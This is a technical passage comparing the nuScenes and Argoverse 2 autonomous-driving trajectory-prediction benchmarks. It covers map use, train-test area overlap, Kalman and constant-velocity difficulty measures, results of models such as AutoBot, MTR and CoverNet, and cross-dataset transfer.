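The two datasets are about equally crowded. Wilson and colleagues count an average of 75 tracks per scenario in nuScenes and 73 in Argoverse 2, but these numbers aren't quite comparable because nuScenes scenarios last 8 seconds and Argoverse 2 scenarios last 11. The average Argoverse 2 track lasts 5.16 seconds, so about 34 road users and other objects are present at any one moment. For nuScenes, Wilson and colleagues give an average of 33 labelled boxes per lidar frame, and Caesar and colleagues count about 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians per labelled moment.

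Wilson and colleagues also report 75 boxes per lidar frame for Argoverse 2, more than twice as many as for nuScenes. This can make Argoverse 2 seem more crowded, but the figure is for its Sensor Dataset, whose scenes they picked by hand for being crowded. That dataset also includes more distant objects, with about 14% of its boxes more than 75 metres away, compared with less than 1% in nuScenes.

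Most of these objects don't affect the target's path. In the Sensor Dataset, only about 28% of vehicles are moving, and many of the others are probably parked. Two scenes with 34 objects each can differ greatly in difficulty if one is a street full of parked cars and the other is a busy junction. Track counts are therefore a poor measure of how often road users have to react to each other.

### How a model uses a lane graph

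The car approaching a junction at 30 km/h is on a lane segment that has a successor, which has its own successor, and so on up to the junction, where the last segment has two: one for going straight and one for turning right. By following these links for 50 metres, a program can list every place the driver could reach within six seconds without changing lanes. The left and right neighbours add the places the driver could reach by changing lanes. The graph therefore reduces a large area of road to a few narrow strips.

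Neural networks use the graph less strictly, because drivers sometimes leave their lane. BLNet is a recent example, tested on nuScenes and on the first Argoverse dataset. Xiong, Chen and Qi (2025), in *Fine-Grained Behavior and Lane Constraints Guided Trajectory Prediction Method*, describe how it works:

1. A program cuts the lane centrelines into short segments. It stores each one as a row of points with its turn direction, its links to earlier segments, and flags for intersections and traffic control. The traffic control flag gives no information about whether a light is red.
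2. The network combines the segments with the tracks, so that the data for each lane reflects the traffic on it and the data for each vehicle reflects the lanes around it.
3. For each future step, the network estimates which segment the target will have reached. On nuScenes there are 12 such steps.
4. The network combines the most probable segments for each step with several learned patterns of driver behaviour, and produces one path for each pattern.
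5. A second stage looks up the lanes nearest to each predicted point and adjusts the path so that it follows a continuous series of lanes.

In step 3, the network computes a number $f_{m,t}$ for each segment $m$ and future step $t$, and turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$s_{m,t} = \frac{\exp(f_{m,t})}{\sum_{n} \exp(f_{n,t})}$$

During training, the correct answer is the segment nearest to the target's true position at that step, so the network is penalised for choosing the wrong lane even when the predicted point is only a few metres off. A plain distance error would penalise a point 3.5 metres ahead in the correct lane as much as one 3.5 metres to the side, in the oncoming lane.

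BLNet has a five-mode minADE of 1.16 m on nuScenes with about 0.6 million parameters, compared with 1.37 m for AutoBot with 1.5 million. Xiong and colleagues report that the lane estimates in step 3 improved accuracy and that the lane adjustment in step 5 improved all their scores. But even the simplest version they tested took the map as input, so their comparison shows the value of using the map in this particular way and doesn't show how much worse the network would do without a map.

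### When the map helps

Access to a map does not necessarily improve a forecast. Wilson and colleagues tested several simple methods on a beta version of Argoverse 2, using them to predict the movement of cars, buses and motorcyclists. The nearest-neighbour method is the track-copying baseline from their breakdown by type of road user. The LSTM is a neural network that reads the past positions one by one, and WIMP is a more advanced network that takes in the map and the other road users.

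| Method | Map | minFDE, 1 mode | minFDE, 6 modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | no | 17.44 m | – |
| Nearest neighbour | no | 11.71 m | 4.94 m |
| Nearest neighbour | yes | 15.51 m | 10.08 m |
| LSTM | no | 8.28 m | – |
| LSTM | yes | 12.71 m | 9.09 m |
| WIMP | yes | 7.71 m | 2.90 m |

Adding the map made both simple methods much worse. The LSTM with a map had a larger error with six guesses than the LSTM without a map had with one. The nearest-neighbour errors are lower here than in the breakdown by type, and Wilson and colleagues do not explain why.

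They call the result surprising and see room for improvement in how these methods use the map. The likely reason is that the simple methods choose a lane centreline that the car seems to be following and predict its motion only along that line. If the driver changes lanes or takes the other branch at a junction, the forecast follows the wrong road, and Argo AI selected its scenarios for such manoeuvres. WIMP can give more or less weight to each lane and did far better with six modes. It also had data on the other road users, so the table does not show how much of its advantage comes from the map.

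To measure how much the map helps prediction, researchers would have to retrain a strong model without it and compare the results. Such figures are hard to find for recent leading models on nuScenes or Argoverse 2. The closest evidence comes from the first Argoverse dataset, which has a three-second horizon. WIMP's six-mode minFDE there is 1.14 m with the map, according to Wilson and colleagues. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) lists 1.39 m for a version without it, which is 22% higher. The miss rate rises from 0.12 to 0.16. The figures with and without the map come from different papers, so this is only a rough estimate.

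The same 2025 paper introduces a network that works without a map and comes close to several map-based models on that dataset, but not all of them. It attributes the remaining gap to the fact that lanes directly limit where a car can go, while a model without a map has to infer those limits from a short record of past motion and the other traffic. The gap is probably larger on a six-second benchmark, because a car covers twice the distance in that time and is more likely to reach a bend or a junction before the forecast ends.

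Liu, Xing and Wang (2024), in *Map-Free Trajectory Prediction with Map Distillation and Hierarchical Encoding*, point out that HD maps are expensive to build and that roadworks can make them wrong. A car may also misjudge its position on the map. Their model therefore learns from maps during training, through knowledge distillation, but needs none when it predicts. They report the best results on the Argoverse dataset among methods that predict without a map. Neither nuScenes nor Argoverse 2 tests what happens when the map is wrong, since both supply a carefully made one.

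Maps can also make up for a lack of driving data. In *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge*, Boulton, Grigore and Wolff (2020) trained CoverNet to recognise which of its preset trajectories would leave the road. This needs only a map and a position on it, so they could create any number of training examples without recording more traffic. On the first Argoverse dataset, this pretraining helped most when the model had few real examples to train on. It should therefore be more useful on nuScenes than on the much larger Argoverse 2.

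### Do models remember the test streets?

Training and test streets overlap in both datasets. Researchers have studied how this overlap affects mainly map building, in which a network draws a map of a vehicle's surroundings from camera images.

*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the training and test areas overlap by roughly 80% in nuScenes and 40% in the Argoverse 2 Sensor Dataset. Lilja and colleagues then redivided both datasets so that the training and test areas were in the same cities but did not overlap. On a scale of 0 to 100, the score of MapTRv2, a leading map-building network, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2.

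Another of their experiments shows more directly that the networks were memorising places. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points under the original division, but by at most 0.7 points under the new one. The extra frames showed the same streets again, which helps only if the test takes place on those streets.

Some map-building researchers now routinely report results with training and test data from separate areas. *Mapping like a Skeptic* (Erdoğan, Barın and Güney, 2025) reports scores of 45.4 on nuScenes and 72.4 on Argoverse 2 with such a split, and *D2HDMap* (2026) also uses separate areas for both datasets. Prediction benchmarks still use the original splits.

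The effect on trajectory prediction is probably smaller. The lanes at a junction are the same on every visit, so a network that predicts lanes can memorise the right answer. Drivers at that junction go different ways, so a trajectory prediction model can memorise only how often they took each exit. It could still recognise the place, however. Argoverse 2 gives lane boundaries in city coordinates, which identify the location exactly. Most models convert these into positions relative to the target, which removes the location but keeps the shape of the junction, and an irregular junction may be recognisable from its shape.

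No study seems to have measured how separating training and test areas affects the standard prediction task of either benchmark, in which models receive tracks and an HD map. The closest is *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026), which tested SparseDrive, a network that uses camera images to do everything from detecting cars to planning a route. When training and test areas were separated on nuScenes, its minADE for cars rose from 0.62 m to 0.76 m and its minFDE from 0.99 m to 1.22 m, both increases of almost a quarter.

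That increase has several possible causes. SparseDrive also became worse at detecting objects, as its detection score fell from 0.418 to 0.328. Poor detection leads to poor forecasts, a problem that a model given finished tracks doesn't have. The two versions were also tested on different scenes, and one set may have been harder.

Poh and colleagues used a cleaner design for their main experiment, on NAVSIM, a benchmark for planning a car's own path. They trained each planner twice, once on the original division of the data and once with the training and test areas separated, and tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen in training. Separating the areas lowered the scores of the camera- and lidar-based planners by 3.4 to 6.1 points out of 100. A simple planner that received only data on the car's own motion, and so could not recognise a place, lost 1.5 points.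 The planner with the largest loss scored 6.9 points lower in places where an original training drive had passed and 0.7 points lower elsewhere.

The same design would work for Argoverse 2 forecasting, because Argoverse's software lets users work out where scenarios lie relative to one another. The overlap there is probably greater than in the Sensor Dataset, because the 200,000 training scenarios cover 2,220 km of road, an average of one every 11 metres, and Argo AI's preference for junctions concentrates them further.

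Some training and test scenarios may come from the same drive. Wilson and colleagues do not say whether their random split kept two scenarios from one drive together. If it did not, a test scenario from such a pair would have an 80% chance of having the other in the training set, with many of the same cars in the same place a few seconds earlier or later.

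## Which benchmark is harder, and by what measure?

Either benchmark can look harder, depending on which leaderboard scores are compared. *UniTraj*'s version of MTR took first place on nuScenes with a minADE of 0.96 m over five modes. BANet led Argoverse 2 in late 2022 with a brier-minFDE of 1.92 and a minADE of 0.71 m, both over six modes. Comparing the minADE scores makes nuScenes look harder. Argoverse 2 looks twice as hard only when BANet's brier-minFDE is compared with MTR's minADE, which is a different metric.

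The benchmarks also differ in the length of the history and in the kinds of road user they score. Even the same forecast gets different average errors, because nuScenes measures the error at 12 moments, starting half a second ahead, and Argoverse 2 measures it at 60, starting a tenth of a second ahead. If the error grows by one metre per second, the average is 3.25 m on nuScenes and 3.05 m on Argoverse 2, so the nuScenes figure is 7% higher only because of when the error is measured.

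Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) point out in *STEP* that papers using the same dataset can include different parts of it, and that slight differences can greatly affect the results. For Argoverse 2, Pei and colleagues count about 200,000 training sequences, while *UniTraj*, which keeps only vehicles, has about 180,000. A fair comparison has to use the same rules for every method, and methods that need no training are the easiest to compare.

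### Extrapolating the current motion

The constant-velocity method assumes that a road user will keep its present speed and direction. If $y_0$ is the current position and $v$ the current velocity, the forecast for time $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_t = y_0 + v\,t$$

The method is a useful measure of difficulty because it uses no information about roads or traffic, so movement it predicts well is easy to predict.

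Wilson and colleagues report a final error of 17.44 m for this method on the beta release of Argoverse 2, and Phan-Minh and colleagues report 11.21 m on nuScenes. Taken at face value, these errors mean that the Argoverse 2 targets are more than 50% harder to extrapolate. Wilson and colleagues attribute the poor result on Argoverse 2 to the selection of scenarios with unusual motion.

A simpler cause, the way each paper estimated speed, is more likely. *Learned versus Kinematic Trajectory Prediction under Reduced Observation Frequency* (Gadzhiev and Morochko, 2026) reports a final error of 11.62 m for the method on 24,984 scenarios from the released Argoverse 2 test set, with speed calculated from the last two recorded positions. Wilson and colleagues do not say how they estimated speed, but the paper on the first Argoverse dataset used the average over the whole history. Suppose a car has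 braked steadily from 14 m/s to 4 m/s during its five seconds of history. Its average speed is 9 m/s, so the forecast puts it 54 metres ahead after six seconds, while its current speed gives 24 metres. When Gadzhiev and Morochko tried both versions on vehicles from the training data, the average error was 8.35 m with the average speed and 4.65 m with the latest speed.

| Method | Data | Average error | Final error |
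|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, Wilson and colleagues | Argoverse 2 beta, vehicles, buses and motorcyclists | 7.75 m | 17.44 m |
| Constant velocity, Gadzhiev and Morochko | Argoverse 2 test set, all types | 4.40 m | 11.62 m |
| The same with history at 2 Hz | Argoverse 2 test set, all types | 4.71 m | 12.16 m |
| Constant velocity, Phan-Minh and colleagues | nuScenes, vehicles | 4.61 m | 11.21 m |
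| Physics oracle, Phan-Minh and colleagues | nuScenes, vehicles | 3.70 m | 9.09 m |

The comparison still needs two corrections. The Argoverse 2 test set includes pedestrians, whose average error is below 1 m, and they lower the overall figure. The final error for vehicles and buses alone is at most 12.7 m, the value it would have if every pedestrian and two-wheeler had an error of zero. The average errors for vehicles are almost equal, at 4.65 m on Argoverse 2 and 4.61 m on nuScenes, but nuScenes measures error less often, which inflates its figure by about 7%. With both corrections, vehicle movement seems roughly a tenth harder to extrapolate on Argoverse 2 than on nuScenes.

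The stronger baseline also weakens one of Wilson and colleagues' arguments. On the first Argoverse dataset, a constant-velocity forecast had a lower error (7.89 m) than a nearest-neighbour method that used the map (8.12 m). On the Argoverse 2 beta it had a higher error (17.44 m against 15.51 m), which they took as further proof that the new dataset has more varied motion. A constant-velocity forecast with an error near 12 m would probably have been more accurate than the nearest-neighbour method there too.

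The physics oracle on nuScenes isn't comparable with any of these baselines, because it uses the true path to choose the best of its four extrapolations, two of which assume constant acceleration. A fair comparison would need the same oracle on Argoverse 2, but Phan-Minh and colleagues calculated it only for nuScenes and their private Singapore data. Its average error was lower than that of constant velocity by a fifth on nuScenes and by almost half on the Singapore data.

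Recording errors also affect extrapolation, especially when it uses acceleration. If the latest of three positions, a tenth of a second apart, is wrong by one centimetre, the estimated acceleration is wrong by 1 m/s², which puts the forecast about 18 metres off after six seconds. With half a second between positions, the same mistake puts the forecast less than one metre off. In Gadzhiev and Morochko's tests, the final error of the constant-acceleration method fell from 30.44 m with a 10 Hz history to 19.48 m at 2 Hz. An oracle that includes acceleration would therefore partly measure how smooth the tracks are.

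### Kalman difficulty

*UniTraj* uses a more careful kind of extrapolation to grade individual samples. A Kalman filter, named after Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1960, estimates how an object is moving from a series of imprecise measurements. In the usual version for vehicles, the filter keeps an estimate $\hat{s}$ of the car's position and velocity, and repeats two steps for each recorded position $z_t$:

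$$\hat{s}^{-}_t = F\,\hat{s}_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{s}_t = \hat{s}^{-}_t + G_t\,\left(z_t - H\,\hat{s}^{-}_t\right)$$

The filter first uses $F$ to move the old estimate forward at constant velocity. It then compares the result with the recorded position ($H$ picks the position out of the estimate) and corrects part of the difference. The gain $G_t$ sets the fraction corrected, depending on how noisy the measurements are assumed to be. If a car's predicted position is 10.0 m, its recorded position is 10.4 m and the gain for position is 0.5, the new estimate is 10.2 m, and the estimated speed also rises a little.

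When the history ends, there are no more positions to correct with, so the filter repeats only the first step until the end of the horizon. The Kalman difficulty of a sample is the distance between the point it reaches and the true endpoint:

$$D = \lVert \hat{y}^{\text{Kalman}}_T - y_T \rVert$$

For the car approaching a junction at 30 km/h, the difficulty is close to zero if the driver keeps the same speed and about 25 metres if the driver stops at a line 25 metres ahead. A one-centimetre measurement error matters less here than in the plain constant-velocity method, because the filter averages out some of the noise.

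*UniTraj* calculated this for the vehicle samples of both datasets. The easiest band, below 10 metres, contains about 42% of nuScenes samples and 46% of Argoverse 2 samples, compared with only about 24% for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. In both nuScenes and Argoverse 2, the numbers fall sharply in the harder bands. So by this measure Argoverse 2 is slightly easier than nuScenes, even though Argo AI searched its recordings for difficult scenarios.

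Stationary cars are the easiest samples to predict, so their removal from nuScenes explains a little of the difference. Gadzhiev and Morochko found that 1.8% of the focal agents in the Argoverse 2 test set move less than one metre. Removing these agents would lower the 46% to about 45%.

Only one of Argo AI's five criteria for selecting Argoverse 2 scenarios concerns unusual motion. A car that drives straight through a busy junction at a steady speed can score highly for map complexity, nearby road users and crossing the ego vehicle's route, and still have a Kalman difficulty near zero. The selection program also picks the highest-scoring track in each window, so it may pick an ordinary one if nothing more unusual happened there.

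The direction of travel shows a similar pattern. *UniTraj* sorted the samples by trajectory type, such as straight, left turn and U-turn, and found that straight paths make up 54% to 68% of each of the three datasets. The Waymo dataset has about twice as many left and right turns as the other two. Gadzhiev and Morochko used a different definition and included pedestrians and cyclists. In the Argoverse 2 test set, they counted 74% of focal agents as straight (a change of heading below 15 degrees) and 13% as turning (more than 45 degrees).

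Straight paths can still be hard to predict, because a car often travels in a straight line when it brakes for a red light or pulls away on green. Gadzhiev and Morochko trained a small network that receives only the target's own past positions. On straight paths, its average error was 27% to 30% lower than the better of their two extrapolation methods. They suspect that the network learned typical patterns of braking and starting, but they did not measure speed changes to check. Both benchmarks may contain many hard cases that a count of turns misses.

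Kalman difficulty is also an imperfect guide to the errors of trained models. In *UniTraj*, MTR's brier-minFDE on nuScenes was 2.73 for samples with a Kalman difficulty below 30 metres, 4.52 for those between 30 and 50, and 4.25 for those between 50 and 100. On the Waymo dataset, AutoBot did about as well on medium samples (2.46) as on easy ones (2.52). A large Kalman difficulty may reflect a bend in the road, which a network with a map can predict but the filter cannot.

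These results show that the mix of samples can have only a limited effect. If the four-point difference between the datasets came entirely from samples moving from MTR's medium band to its easy band, MTR's average brier-minFDE would change by only about 0.07. The actual differences between the two benchmarks are ten times as large.

### Newer ways to measure a scenario

Kalman difficulty describes one road user's path but not the traffic around it. Several recent papers try to describe the whole scene. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) turns each moment into a graph whose nodes are road users and whose links record who is ahead of, beside or opposite whom. The method finds these relations from the lane graph, searching up to 100 metres ahead in the same lane and up to 50 metres away in neighbouring lanes. It then removes links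 that the others already imply, so three cars in a row need only two links.

Mühlenstädt and Bause use these graphs in two ways. First, they match each scene against a list of standard situations, such as a car following another with a third in the next lane, and count how much of the traffic the list covers. Second, they train a network to place similar scenes close together, which helps to find unusual ones. They applied the method to Argoverse 2 and to scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. It should also work on nuScenes, which has both tracks and a lane graph, and the results would show how much variety each dataset contains.

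A benchmark with more varied scenes is not necessarily harder. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) notes that using a simple count to check whether a planner's training data covers a certain kind of scene assumes that all scenes are equally easy to learn. It therefore adds an estimate of static complexity, which depends on features such as the road layout. Earlier work that it builds on also measures dynamic complexity, which depends on the other vehicles. For nuScenes and Argoverse 2, someone would still have to show that such estimates predict a trained model's error better than Kalman difficulty does.

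A scenario's difficulty also depends on when the benchmark divides past from future. *SHARP* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks divide each scenario only once, and it instead tests models at several points in the same scenario, with histories and horizons of different lengths. A car turning right at a junction is hard to predict two seconds before the driver brakes and much easier one second after. Argoverse 2 always divides a scenario at the five-second mark, so the difficulty of predicting the turn depends partly on whether the driver has begun to brake by then.

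### One model under the same rules

The most direct way to compare the benchmarks is to train the same network separately on each dataset and test it on held-out data from that dataset. *UniTraj* did this for vehicles only, with two seconds of history, a six-second horizon, six modes and the same map range and resolution. This setup leaves out three of the five seconds of history that Argoverse 2 normally provides. Gadzhiev and Morochko's results give a rough idea of how much Argoverse 2's standard input reduces error. Their network's average error on Argoverse 2 was 3.54 m when it received only five positions over two seconds, which is the nuScenes format, and 3.11 m when it received all 50 positions.

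Even without that advantage, Argoverse 2 produced much lower errors. The table gives AutoBot's results.

| Score | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| brier-minFDE | 3.36 | 2.51 |
| minFDE | 2.62 m | 1.70 m |
| minADE | 1.21 m | 0.85 m |
| Miss rate (endpoint more than 2 m away) | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| brier-minFDE with 30,000 training samples | 3.38 | 2.90 |

nuScenes is harder by all four scores, and the two larger models also did worse on it. Brier-minFDE was 0.78 higher on nuScenes for MTR and 0.68 higher for Wayformer. The difference comes from distance error and not from the confidence penalty. Subtracting minFDE from AutoBot's brier-minFDE shows that this penalty averaged 0.74 on nuScenes and 0.81 on Argoverse 2.

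But AutoBot had about 180,000 training samples from Argoverse 2 and only 32,000 from nuScenes. *UniTraj* repeated the experiment with 30,000 random samples from each. The score rose from 2.51 to 2.90 on Argoverse 2 but hardly changed on nuScenes, where the training set was only slightly smaller than before. The gap between the datasets shrank from 0.85 to 0.48, so the amount of training data accounted for about 44% of the original gap.

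The remaining gap of 0.48 is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. *UniTraj* gives one result per setting, without the spread between repeated runs. Its test of synthetic training data also lists a brier-minFDE of 3.55 for AutoBot trained on nuScenes alone, compared with 3.36 elsewhere in the paper, and does not explain the difference of 0.19 between what appear to be two runs of the same experiment.

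### A second model with a different result

*Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction* (Schlauch, Wirth and Klein, 2024) tested CoverNet on both datasets while studying how well models cope with little training data. It used only vehicles and one second of history, and trained each version five times. Unlike *UniTraj*, it kept nuScenes at 2 Hz and Argoverse 2 at 10 Hz.

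With all the training data, the final error of the most probable trajectory was 10.94 m on nuScenes and 8.96 m on Argoverse 2, a gap of almost two metres in the same direction as AutoBot's. They also trained on fixed random fractions of each dataset. Half of the nuScenes data and a tenth of the Argoverse 2 data happen to contain almost the same number of examples, as do 5% of nuScenes and 1% of Argoverse 2, so their results allow two comparisons at equal size:

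| Training examples | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,600 from each | 12.81 ± 0.38 m | 14.15 ± 0.62 m |
| About 16,100 from each | 11.46 ± 0.60 m | 11.43 ± 0.16 m |
| All (32,186 and 161,379) | 10.94 ± 0.27 m | 8.96 ± 0.15 m |

With 16,100 examples from each, the gap between the datasets disappears, but with 1,600, Argoverse 2 is harder. Schlauch and colleagues also tested three modified versions of CoverNet, two of which first learned to identify trajectories that stay on the road. The modified versions had errors 0.1 to 0.4 m higher on Argoverse 2 than on nuScenes with 16,100 examples, and 0.6 to 0.9 m higher with 1,600.

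Dataset size can explain any extra difficulty CoverNet has with nuScenes, but not all of AutoBot's. One reason may be that CoverNet is less precise. It can only choose from a fixed list of trajectories, 415 for nuScenes and 518 for Argoverse 2, and the lists guarantee a match only to within four metres. AutoBot can output any coordinates, and its best mode ends about two metres from the truth. At that precision, small errors in the recorded tracks and in the estimated speed could matter much more. The number of modes probably isn't the reason, because CoverNet's minADE over five modes at 16,100 examples was 2.37 m on nuScenes and 2.25 m on Argoverse 2, and the different timing of the checks could account for that difference.

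Schlauch and colleagues' figures also show that CoverNet learns little from nuScenes. Its final error of 10.94 m is only 2% lower than the 11.21 m that Phan-Minh and colleagues got by assuming constant velocity. On Argoverse 2, the improvement over constant velocity is at least 23%. The two benchmarks' scenes are about equally hard to extrapolate, so most of that difference must come from what a network can learn from each training set.

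### What could explain the rest of AutoBot's gap?

Interpolation is the easiest possible cause to quantify. *UniTraj* uses 10 Hz for all tracks, so most of its nuScenes positions are interpolated, and speeds calculated from them lag when a driver brakes. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s², the latest speed is 1 m/s too high, which leads to an error of six metres when extrapolated over six seconds. A network can learn to partly correct for this, but it can't recover details that the labels never contained.

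Gadzhiev and Morochko tested this on Argoverse 2 by thinning the history from 10 Hz to 2 Hz and leaving the future unchanged. Their network's final error rose 8%, from 8.25 m to 8.88 m, even after they retrained it for the sparse data. A network trained at 10 Hz did just as well (8.85 m) when straight-line interpolation filled the gaps in the thinned history. At this rate, interpolation therefore adds no error of its own, and the loss comes from the missing positions. If AutoBot's error of 2.90 on Argoverse 2 rose by the same 8%, that would account for about 0.2 of the 0.48.

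The sampling rate may account for less of the difference between the benchmarks than Gadzhiev and Morochko's result suggests, because their network saw neither the map nor other road users, which can make up for gaps in the target's history. They cite an experiment by Schumann and colleagues on Argoverse 2 with four models that use both, in which the most densely sampled history often gave the worst results. Neither test used AutoBot, and neither used a two-second history at both sampling rates.

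The labels may also affect difficulty, because the smoothed tracks of Argoverse 2 may be easier to predict than the hand-labelled tracks of nuScenes. Measuring this effect would require labelling the same scenes both ways and testing one model on each version, which no study of these two datasets seems to have done.

nuScenes was recorded in Singapore, where drivers keep left, and Boston, which has an irregular street plan, but its roads may not be harder to predict than those in Argoverse 2. *UniTraj* reports results from nuPlan, a later dataset from the makers of nuScenes that covers both cities as well as Pittsburgh, one of the Argoverse 2 cities. When AutoBot was trained on 10,000 samples from a single city and tested there, its brier-minFDE was 2.1 in Singapore, 2.2 in Boston and 2.4 in Pittsburgh. The two nuScenes cities were therefore slightly easier than Pittsburgh when the recording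 methods and the amount of data were the same. Learning left-hand and right-hand traffic together from a small dataset may still make nuScenes harder, but nobody has separated this effect from the other causes.

The remaining explanation is the overlap between nuScenes examples. Thirty thousand random samples from Argoverse 2 come from 30,000 different scenarios, whereas the same number from nuScenes come from a few hundred scenes, and many of them show the same car half a second apart. The equal-size experiment therefore matched the number of samples but not the number of separate events. CoverNet's results fit this explanation, since going from 1,600 to 16,100 examples lowered its error by 1.35 m on nuScenes and by 2.72 m on Argoverse 2.

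### Harder by design, or harder because it is small?

Wilson and colleagues set out to make Argoverse 2 difficult, and they report that WIMP's minFDE was 1.14 m on the first Argoverse dataset and 2.91 m on the second. But the horizon also doubled, from three seconds to six. If a model fails to predict a driver's constant acceleration, the resulting position error grows with the square of the time, so it is four times as large after six seconds as after three. WIMP's error grew by a factor of only 2.6, so the longer horizon alone could account for the increase. Since nuScenes also has a six-second horizon, the increase doesn't show that Argoverse 2 is harder than nuScenes.

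Two results suggest that selecting interesting scenes made Argoverse 2 harder. The movement of its vehicles is about a tenth harder to extrapolate than that of nuScenes vehicles, and CoverNet did worse on Argoverse 2 when trained on very little data from either. Both effects are small, perhaps because the nuScenes scenes were also chosen for being interesting.

Stronger evidence supports the view that models score worse on nuScenes mainly because it is smaller, though size is probably not the only reason. CoverNet's error on Argoverse 2 fell from 11.43 m to 8.96 m when its training data increased tenfold, and nuScenes has only a fifth of that larger amount. MTR's brier-minFDE on nuScenes fell from 2.86 to 2.27 when *UniTraj* trained it on about two million samples from nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo together. The same model scored 1.99 on Argoverse 2, so a gap of 0.28 remained.

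The traffic in the two datasets is about equally hard to predict, though Argoverse 2 may be slightly harder. But the nuScenes benchmark is harder to do well on, because a model has less data to learn from and a less detailed view of each target. So a minFDE of 2 m is a better result on nuScenes than on Argoverse 2.

Researchers could separate most of the remaining causes by making Argoverse 2 resemble nuScenes. They would keep two seconds of history at 2 Hz and cut each 11-second scenario into six or seven overlapping examples, using about 5,000 scenarios to match the 32,000 examples in nuScenes. Overlap and sampling would explain the gap if AutoBot's score on this reduced dataset rose to 3.4, but the labels would be the most likely cause if it stayed near 2.9.

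## Does a model trained on one dataset work on the other?

A model trained on one dataset still makes useful forecasts on the other, but they are much worse than those of a model trained on the test dataset. On Argoverse 2, an MTR network trained on nuScenes has more than twice the error (brier-minFDE) of one trained on Argoverse 2. In the other direction, the error is 30% higher. The size of the training sets explains much of this asymmetry, but not the drop in accuracy itself.

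### Swapping the datasets

*UniTraj* ran these tests under the same rules as its difficulty comparison. The models predicted only vehicles, six seconds ahead from two seconds of history, and every dataset used the same map format and sampling rate. Later work such as *RetroMotion* (2025), a forecasting network trained on Waymo's data, follows these rules for its tests on Argoverse 2.

The table gives MTR's brier-minFDE, where lower is better.

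| Trained on | Training samples | Tested on nuScenes | Tested on Argoverse 2 | Tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |

Because the datasets differ in difficulty, a fair measure of the loss compares two models on the same test data. If $E_{A \to B}$ is the error on dataset $B$ of a model trained on dataset $A$, the transfer loss is

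$$L_{A \to B} = E_{A \to B} - E_{B \to B}$$

MTR's error rises by 2.42 on Argoverse 2 when it is trained on nuScenes instead, and by 0.86 on nuScenes when it is trained on Argoverse 2 instead. In both cases, about nine tenths of the increase is distance error and the rest is a larger confidence penalty. The share of targets that MTR misses by more than 2 metres rises from 0.30 to 0.58 on Argoverse 2, but only from 0.41 to 0.47 on nuScenes. Much of the extra error on nuScenes therefore probably comes from vehicles that the nuScenes-trained model also missed, but by less.

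MTR trained on Argoverse 2 still performs far better on nuScenes than extrapolation does. Its minFDE is 3.10 m, compared with 9.09 m for the physics oracle, which picks the best of four extrapolations.

Waymo's data transfers best to both datasets for all three networks that *UniTraj* tested. But MTR still does slightly worse on nuScenes when trained on 1.8 million Waymo samples than when trained on 32,000 nuScenes samples. Wayformer has the smallest gap, scoring 3.12 when trained on Waymo and 3.06 when trained on nuScenes.

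### Does the asymmetry survive at equal size?

Argoverse 2 has almost six times as many training samples as nuScenes, which could explain why models trained on it transfer better. *UniTraj* therefore repeated the test with AutoBot, using 30,000 random samples from each dataset. On Argoverse 2, AutoBot scored 4.48 when trained on nuScenes and 2.90 when trained on Argoverse 2. On nuScenes, it scored 4.67 when trained on Argoverse 2 and 3.38 when trained on nuScenes. The table compares the transfer losses.

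| Network and training data | nuScenes to Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 to nuScenes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR, all samples | 2.42 | 0.86 | 1.56 |
| Wayformer, all samples | 2.30 | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| AutoBot, all samples | 1.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| AutoBot, 30,000 samples each | 1.58 | 1.29 | 0.29 |

About 70% of AutoBot's asymmetry disappears when the training sets are the same size. The remaining 0.29 is not much larger than the unexplained gap of 0.19 between two apparently identical AutoBot runs in the same paper. *UniTraj* didn't repeat the equal-size test with MTR or Wayformer, which both have a larger asymmetry.

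The difference is clearer on Waymo. When trained on 30,000 samples from a single dataset, AutoBot scored 5.07 on Waymo with Argoverse 2 samples and 6.88 with nuScenes samples (lower is better). Training on Argoverse 2 therefore transfers better to this third dataset, even without its advantage in size. One likely reason is that nuScenes examples overlap heavily.

A different method also finds that the relationship between the two datasets is lopsided. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, trained one network on 24 datasets to compress each scene into 32 numbers. Every dataset then forms a cloud of points, which they approximate with a bell-shaped distribution. To measure how badly a training dataset with distribution $Q$ stands in for a test dataset with distribution $P$, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

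$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \int P(z) \log \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)} \, dz$$

The value is large when $P$ contains many scenes of a kind that is rare in $Q$. In a version of the network trained without three of the datasets, it was 136 when $P$ was nuScenes and $Q$ was Argoverse 2, and 587 when they were swapped. Argoverse 2 therefore covers most of what happens in nuScenes, but nuScenes lacks much of what happens in Argoverse 2.

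To check that the divergence predicts forecasting errors, Westny and colleagues trained a small version of the forecasting network QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23. Across the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and minADE was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both rank the pairs identically. That figure probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the datasets include motorways and pedestrian areas, which are easy to tell apart. The forecasts also covered only three seconds.

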